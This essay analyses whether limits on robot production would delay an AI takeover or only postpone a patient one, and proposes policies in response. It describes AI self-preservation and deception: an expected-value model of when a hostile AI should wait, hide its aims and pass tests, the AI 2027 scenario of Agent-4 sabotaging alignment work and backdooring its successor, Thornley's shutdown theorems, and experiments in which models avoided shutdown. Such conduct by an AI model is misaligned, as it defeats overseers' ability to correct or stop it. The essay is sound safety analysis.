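The timeline comparison uses 10 million humanoids a year as a stand-in for R. If the robots last five years, that rate supports a fleet of 50 million, roughly in line with Cotra's guess that AI today needs the labour of tens of millions of people. The comparison also assumes that people need at least five years to make good use of a delay. Both the production rate and the minimum useful delay are rough choices, and the results change with them.

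The next table gives the shortest doubling time that would leave a five-year window. It assumes the robots are capable by the time factories have made enough of them. In the last column, robotics moves three times as fast once AI can direct a takeover.

| AI could direct a takeover at the start of | Doubling time needed at the ordinary pace | Doubling time needed if robotics then triples in speed |
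|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10 months | 23 months |
| 2035 | 19 months | 32 months |
| 2045 | 32 months | 45 months |

If AI could direct a takeover in 2028, the bottleneck would still matter under most ordinary growth rates. It would last nearly 7 more years with a doubling time of one year, and 16 with a doubling time of two years. Humanoid production has recently doubled about every seven months, a pace that would end the bottleneck within five years of 2028, but IDC's forecast implies slower growth that would let it last at least that long.

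If robotics progressed three times as fast, the window of nearly seven years would shrink to a little over two. At a six-month doubling time, it would last about eight months, less time than it takes to build most factories.

Short robot lifetimes would lengthen the window again. If robots lasted two years instead of five, factories would have to make 2.5 times as many to maintain a fleet of the same size. That would add about eight months to R at a six-month doubling time and more than two and a half years at a two-year doubling time.

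The table leaves out the possibility that factories could mass-produce robots before the robots can do the work. Robots' skills are still narrow, and past forecasts of when they would gain new ones have usually been years too early. Suppose a robot that can do the remaining jobs first appears in 2035, and factories then need about three years to make enough of them, as in Epoch AI's scenario. R would be 2038, however many less capable humanoids companies had already sold. With A in 2028, the window would be ten years at the ordinary pace, or about three if AI tripled the speed of everything.

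On a long timeline, manufacturing alone is unlikely to preserve the bottleneck. If AI could direct a takeover in 2045, it would face a five-year delay only if humanoid production doubled no faster than every 32 months from 2025 onwards. That is about 30 percent growth a year, which is Todd's lower bound, and production more than tripled in 2026. Someone who expects such AI that late and still relies on the bottleneck therefore needs another reason to think it will last. For example, the robots of 2050 might still lack good enough hands, durable parts or the ability to do the last few essential jobs, which more factories could not fix.

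## Whether a physical bottleneck buys safety or only delays a patient AI

Suppose AI could plan a takeover in 2028 but still needed human labour until 2036. The physical bottleneck would delay the takeover by eight years. Those years would make people safer if people used them to prevent the takeover, or if the AI could not keep its goals and its freedom for that long. If the AI could behave well until the robots were ready, people would lose control in 2036 instead of 2028.

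### What people could do with the time

A physical bottleneck would give researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks AI systems short of superintelligence could do useful work on it. But the bottleneck slows robots more than software, so the AI researchers are trying to align would keep improving during that time.

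People would also have more chances to notice misbehaviour. An AI with hidden aims would have to keep them hidden through eight years of tests, monitoring and ordinary work. Its robots would be harder to hide than its plans, because producing millions of them would take many large factories.

As long as the AI depended on people to maintain it, it would have a reason for restraint. Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, point out that short battery life and limited movement give designers time to make robots safer. They expect this time to shrink if AI begins to design and test the hardware.

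Most of these benefits depend on somebody acting. Inspectors can count robot factories, but a factory that a hostile AI hopes to use one day may be an ordinary warehouse robot factory, or look exactly like one.

### An AI that waits

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky describes what hostile AIs might do during the delay. In his scenario, companies run huge numbers of AIs because they are profitable, and let them operate cars, robots and perhaps military drones. The AIs mostly behave, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. People catch a few AIs making trouble, but the world keeps using AI.

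The AIs also need somewhere to work where nobody will shut them down. If human allies provided the site, it would officially be human property, so the authorities might not recognise the danger. Manufacturers, knowingly or not, might build large numbers of robots with back doors that let the AIs take control. In this scenario, people remove the bottleneck themselves because they want what the robots produce.

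AI 2027, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a similar story in much more detail. In September 2027 an imaginary company, OpenBrain, has an AI, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. Its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain intended, but it does not try to escape from its data centre. If Agent-4 seems trustworthy, OpenBrain will let it design its successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself.

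OpenBrain finds some evidence that Agent-4 is working against it. When a weaker AI adds random noise to Agent-4, some of Agent-4's alignment research improves, as though it had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. But the evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

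In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup by December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down. Instead, it gives excellent advice, lobbies politicians and gains autonomy. OpenBrain releases it to the public in 2028, and a robot economy then grows rapidly with human approval. In 2030 a successor AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and the robots carry on expanding.

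According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the real world has moved about 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario. If that pace continued, something like Agent-4 would arrive between December 2027 and September 2028. The scenario's roughly two-year robot build-up is harder to believe, because replacing everyone that quickly would take far more robots than Epoch AI thinks factories could make by 2030. However, Epoch AI assumes human engineers, while the scenario has superintelligent ones.

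In the scenario's second ending, the committee votes to slow OpenBrain down, and humans stay in control. The vote comes before the robot build-up, so even in this story a delay can change the outcome as well as the date. The first ending shows only that waiting is a coherent plan for an AI. Whether it is a good plan depends on the risks the AI runs in the meantime.

### What an AI stands to gain and lose

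Carlsmith lists what must be true for an AI to try to take power. The AI must be able to make plans and stick to them, and it must consider takeover among those plans. It must care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to happen and be useful. Finally, it must judge its best plan for taking power to be better than its best alternative.

Carlsmith explains the last condition with the example of an employee who wonders whether to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how content she is with her present job.

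The physical bottleneck makes a takeover less attractive to an AI. Without robots, a takeover is more likely to fail. Success is also worth less, because an AI that killed the human workers it still needed would inherit a failing power grid. Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* compares such a prize to a flourishing kingdom that someone could seize only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI with few routes to power would also find it harder to avoid those its training had made it dislike, such as deceiving people.

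Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk assumes an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI would have little reason to worry about failure and could choose a route that violated none of its scruples, so even a slight preference for being in charge might be enough for it to try. This assumption is probably false while the physical bottleneck lasts, and people can still influence the AI's decision by changing what it wants or what it can do. Capable robots would make the assumption more accurate.

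An AI that cares only about finishing today's work has no use for robots that arrive in 2036. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AI that cares about the future without any time limit, and notes that many jobs need only a short horizon. But a company might well want an AI to help it grow over the next five years, and someone saving for retirement needs plans that cover decades. An AI could also acquire a very long horizon by accident, for example if it learned to prevent harm no matter how far in the future.

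### The price of waiting

Suppose an AI that acted today would succeed with probability 0.05. If it waited five years for robots and survived, it would succeed with probability 0.6. Each year there is a probability r that people retrain it, replace it with a model that has other goals, or discover what it is planning. I.e. r is the yearly chance of removal, and the value of waiting is

0.6 × (1 − r)⁵

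At a 30 percent yearly chance of removal, this comes to 0.10. That is twice the value of acting now, so the AI should wait. At 45 percent it comes to 0.03, and the AI does better to act at once. The two choices are equally good when

r = 1 − (0.05 / 0.6)^(1/5) ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent a year.

These probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows that a delay does more than postpone the AI's plans. The longer the AI has to wait, the lower the removal rate at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

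| Years until the robots are ready | Yearly removal rate above which waiting is worse than acting now |
|---|---|
| 2 | 71% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 48 | 5% |

The eight-year row matches the delay window under Cotra's forecast, and the 48-year row matches Lee's. If Lee is right, an AI that faced even a 5 percent yearly risk would gain nothing by waiting.

A longer delay reduces the AI's chance of a successful takeover by a much larger proportion when people are vigilant. Extending the delay from five years to ten cuts that chance from 10 percent to less than 2 percent at a 30 percent removal rate, but only from 46 percent to 36 percent at a 5 percent removal rate.

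An AI with long-term aims may care less about its own survival than about the survival of its goals. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and then designs Agent-5. AI companies now release new leading models every few months, which might suggest that removal rates are far above 39 percent, but a removed model may already have passed on its goals. If r is the yearly chance of removal and s is the chance that a removed model has passed on its goals, the yearly chance of losing those goals is r(1 − s). With r at 45 percent and s at 50 percent, waiting is worth 0.17 instead of 0.03. At the same r, a 13 percent chance of passing on its goals would be enough to make waiting the better choice.

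But passing on goals is hard. Agent-4 has to solve an alignment problem of its own, and in the scenario it has 300,000 copies working on this at 60 times human speed. An earlier and weaker AI might not know how to make its successor share its goals. The removal rate that matters is therefore probably highest for the first AIs that want power and lower for later ones, unless people keep AI from controlling the training of its successors.

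The AI could also choose not to seek power at all. It might get some of what it wants by doing its job, trading with people or persuading them. If a successful takeover is worth 1, a failed one 0 and this peaceful life 0.2, then attempting a takeover now is a bad choice, because it is worth only 0.05. Once the robots arrive, an attempt is worth 0.6, which is more than the peaceful life. The AI does not have to choose between cooperating and waiting during the five years before then, because they are the same thing. To keep it peaceful after that, people would have to offer it more or make sure that robots improved its chances less.

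### Patience and the off switch

The calculation assumes that people set the removal rate, but an AI could try to lower it. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an AI that pursues its goals competently, shuts down when someone presses a button, and never tries to influence whether anyone presses it. He proves three theorems that suggest this is difficult. The third concerns patience, meaning a willingness to give up something now for more later.

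*The shutdown problem* illustrates the result with an AI whose goal is to discover facts. To be useful at all, the AI should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today. Suppose it also does not care whether it shuts down tomorrow or spends tomorrow discovering nothing and shuts down afterwards. It can then either discover 50 facts today and let someone switch it off tomorrow, or spend today preventing the shutdown and discover 101 facts tomorrow.

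This AI is indifferent between discovering 50 facts today then shutting down tomorrow, and discovering 50 facts today then wasting tomorrow. But it would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than discover 50 today and waste tomorrow. If its preferences are consistent, it therefore prefers to prevent the shutdown, even if that means giving up the 50 facts it could discover today. A more patient AI would give up more.

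An AI patient enough to wait years for robots would also make large sacrifices to survive until they arrived. It might turn down opportunities, do years of excellent work or spend most of its effort looking harmless. Thornley's remaining hope for this approach, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) also identifies, is that people can ensure that interfering with the shutdown button requires a greater sacrifice than the AI is willing to make. An AI that wants to keep its servers running has to deceive or recruit people if it has no robots, but with robots it could also guard the building.

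Thornley considers training AI to be impatient by giving it smaller rewards for later results. But a little impatience could encourage an early takeover attempt. If the AI in the example valued a takeover 15 percent less for each year of delay, waiting would be worth about 0.045 at a 30 percent removal rate, and the AI would prefer to act now. Much greater impatience would rule out even an early attempt, since a quick takeover still takes time. Thornley accepts, however, that it would also make the AI useless for any long project.

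Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such results tell us much about catastrophe. An AI may have many goals, and some, such as respect for what people want, could outweigh its interest in staying on. A catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals an AI might have. An AI that prefers to carry on may still stop when told to, just as Thorstad's dog drops something disgusting it has found when he asks, even though it would rather eat it.

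These are good reasons to doubt that every capable AI would wait for a chance to take over, but they don't make the physical bottleneck any more useful against an AI that would wait. Thorstad also points out that technical fixes for the shutdown problem make models perform worse, which he calls a safety tax. Whether an impatient AI is worth the loss in performance depends on how likely a patient, hostile AI is, which we can't determine from the theorems.

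### Early, weak attempts

If people replace models quickly and an AI cannot pass on its goals, it has a poor chance of gaining power now and almost no chance later. An AI that wanted power badly enough might then make an attempt with a 5 percent chance of success. Most such attempts would fail, probably while people could still repair the damage.

A failed attempt to take power would give people proof that an AI had wanted it, rather than just an argument that one might. Investigators could learn from records of the attempt which safeguards had stopped the AI, how long it had been planning and whether other copies had helped. Governments that had ignored theoretical warnings might agree to slow down. None of this would happen if the AI waited quietly and made its strongest attempt first.

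But it is dangerous to rely on an AI's attempts being weak. If ten AIs each made an independent attempt with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Even a failed attempt could kill many people.

People may also draw the wrong lesson from AIs' failed attempts to gain power. Developers would train the next model not to do what the last one did, but it might learn to hide such behaviour rather than give it up. Failures also remove the impatient AIs, leaving those that do not want power and those willing to wait for it. A long quiet period after a few failed attempts would be reassuring only if people could tell which kind they had.

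Evidence short of an outright attempt is even harder to interpret. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. But when a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, they stopped resisting. The models may just have been trying to finish the task.

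In *AI 2027* the warning is much stronger, and the committee still votes to continue. A race with a rival gives people a reason to prefer the innocent explanation. High turnover may therefore produce warnings that people don't act on.

### Slow robots, then a sudden catch-up

So far the example has assumed that robots arrive all at once, in the fifth year. multipliercg asks how plausible it is that progress in AI will bring sudden progress in robotics. One reason to expect sudden progress is that companies could by then have built many robots that lacked only good software. Some people worry that this would be worse than steady progress, because society would have no time to get used to capable robots before they were everywhere.

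Alt and colleagues think a sudden change is less likely than it sounds. They argue that acting in the world takes many different skills, so robotics is not a single problem that a superintelligent AI could solve. Robots would acquire those skills through a transition that leaves people time to choose what kind of machines they want. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes an even slower possibility, a process lasting decades in which AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the results to get smarter again.

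We can use the waiting calculation to compare the two paths. Suppose progress is steady, so the AI's chance of success rises by the same amount each year, from 0.05 now to 0.6 in year five. The yearly removal rate is again 30 percent.

| Year of the attempt | Chance of success if the AI tries | Chance that the AI is still there to try | Value of planning to act that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
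| 1 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

With steady progress, the AI's best time to act is year two, though year three is almost as good. Its overall chance of success is 13 percent, compared with 10 percent if the robots arrive suddenly in year five. Steady progress is slightly worse for people in this respect because it gives the AI useful robots sooner.

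However, steady progress is much more likely to give people a warning. The AI has a 49 percent chance of lasting until year two, and its attempt then fails 73 percent of the time, so people have about a 36 percent chance of seeing a failed takeover. If the robots arrive suddenly, that chance is about 7 percent. If the removal rate were 10 percent instead of 30, the AI would wait until year five on either path, and steady progress would give no such warning.

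The stronger reason to fear a sudden catch-up is that institutions often act only after something has gone wrong. Perlo and colleagues expect engineers to develop many safety measures only after robots have caused harm on a large scale. With steady progress, accidents and hijackings would happen while robots were still few and clumsy, and lawmakers could respond to them. If robots instead disappointed for years and then improved suddenly, people might already have dismissed the whole subject. A slow start helps only if people use the time to prepare for robots that do not exist yet.

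### Rules for robots

Perlo and colleagues want governments to require safety tests before a robot with advanced AI enters public use. The maker would have to disclose how it trained the system and where it is meant to work. The European Union's Machinery Regulation already does something similar by forbidding a machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". Perlo and colleagues also propose clear rules about who pays when an autonomous robot injures someone, and recorders like the black boxes in aircraft.

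Such rules would mainly prevent accidents. An AI waiting for a better opportunity would try to pass the tests, and Agent-4 passes in *AI 2027* because the tests are shorter and simpler than its real work. Liability encourages companies to be careful, but it would not deter an AI that expected to be in charge by the time anyone sued. The recorders could do more, because a good record of what robots did makes people more likely to discover a plan early, which raises the removal rate in the waiting calculation.

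The RAND proposals for secure updates and limited abilities would instead reduce what an AI could gain from robots that people already own. In the calculation, that lowers the AI's chance of success once the robots are ready.

People could also prepare to manage without the machines. *The Law of Stop* discusses a proposed design for an AI that accepts being switched off. The design works only if the surrounding infrastructure can reach a safe state afterwards. If a city's water and power depend on an AI's robots, people will be reluctant to switch it off on suspicion alone. Ukrainian staff could restore power by hand after the 2015 cyberattack on the grid because they still knew how. Alt and colleagues warn that when machines take over a process, people lose the practical understanding they need to run or even supervise it. Keeping that knowledge would mean paying staff to practise work that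 robots do more cheaply.

### Keeping some work in human hands

A bolder idea is to deliberately keep the bottleneck. multipliercg asks whether people could make AI more reliant on them. Perlo and colleagues ask whether the law should let robots build other robots, and suggest that governments consider barring robots from some kinds of work. Neither source gives a detailed plan.

One plan would be to require that people do a few jobs that AI needs to keep running, such as servicing power stations or the machines that print chips. AI becomes self-sufficient only when machines can do every essential job, so reserving even one for people could in principle delay that point. This might cost little at first because, as Binder argued, production could grow a great deal before there were too few people for the remaining tasks. The cost would rise after that, and workers would still face any dangers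 in the reserved jobs.

A physical bottleneck would also be useful even if AI had no goals of its own. Alt and colleagues point out that a coup has always needed soldiers willing to take part, and that an automated army would remove this check. If armed forces had to keep people in essential roles, a few leaders with obedient robots would find it harder to seize power.

Such rules have some precedent. Perlo and colleagues cite an American dockworkers' union that successfully challenged port automation, though they call such victories isolated. The dockworkers wanted to protect their jobs, not to restrain AI, but a safety rule that also protected jobs would have supporters who cared little about AI takeover.

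Reserving work for a few hundred human specialists would be cheap, but an AI could bribe, deceive or capture them. It would be much safer to reserve the work for millions of people, though also much more expensive. A law against using machines for the work would not stop companies from building machines that could do it. If a company had already built capable robots for similar jobs, an AI that took control could ignore the law and put them to work the same day. The law would therefore have to prevent people from building the necessary machines as well as using them.

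A law that reserved essential physical jobs for people would have to survive years of pressure to repeal it. Robots would be cheaper than the protected workers, and governments would get some of their advice from AI. Alt and colleagues expect international competition to push countries into using robots before anyone has made them safe. A country that kept its bottleneck while a rival gave up its own would keep paying more for labor without getting much of the protection.

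How hard an agreement would be to reach depends on which work it restricts. Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids, so a limit on robots building robots would achieve little without China. One company in the Netherlands makes all of the most advanced chip-printing machines, so a rule that only people may build and service them could start with a single government.
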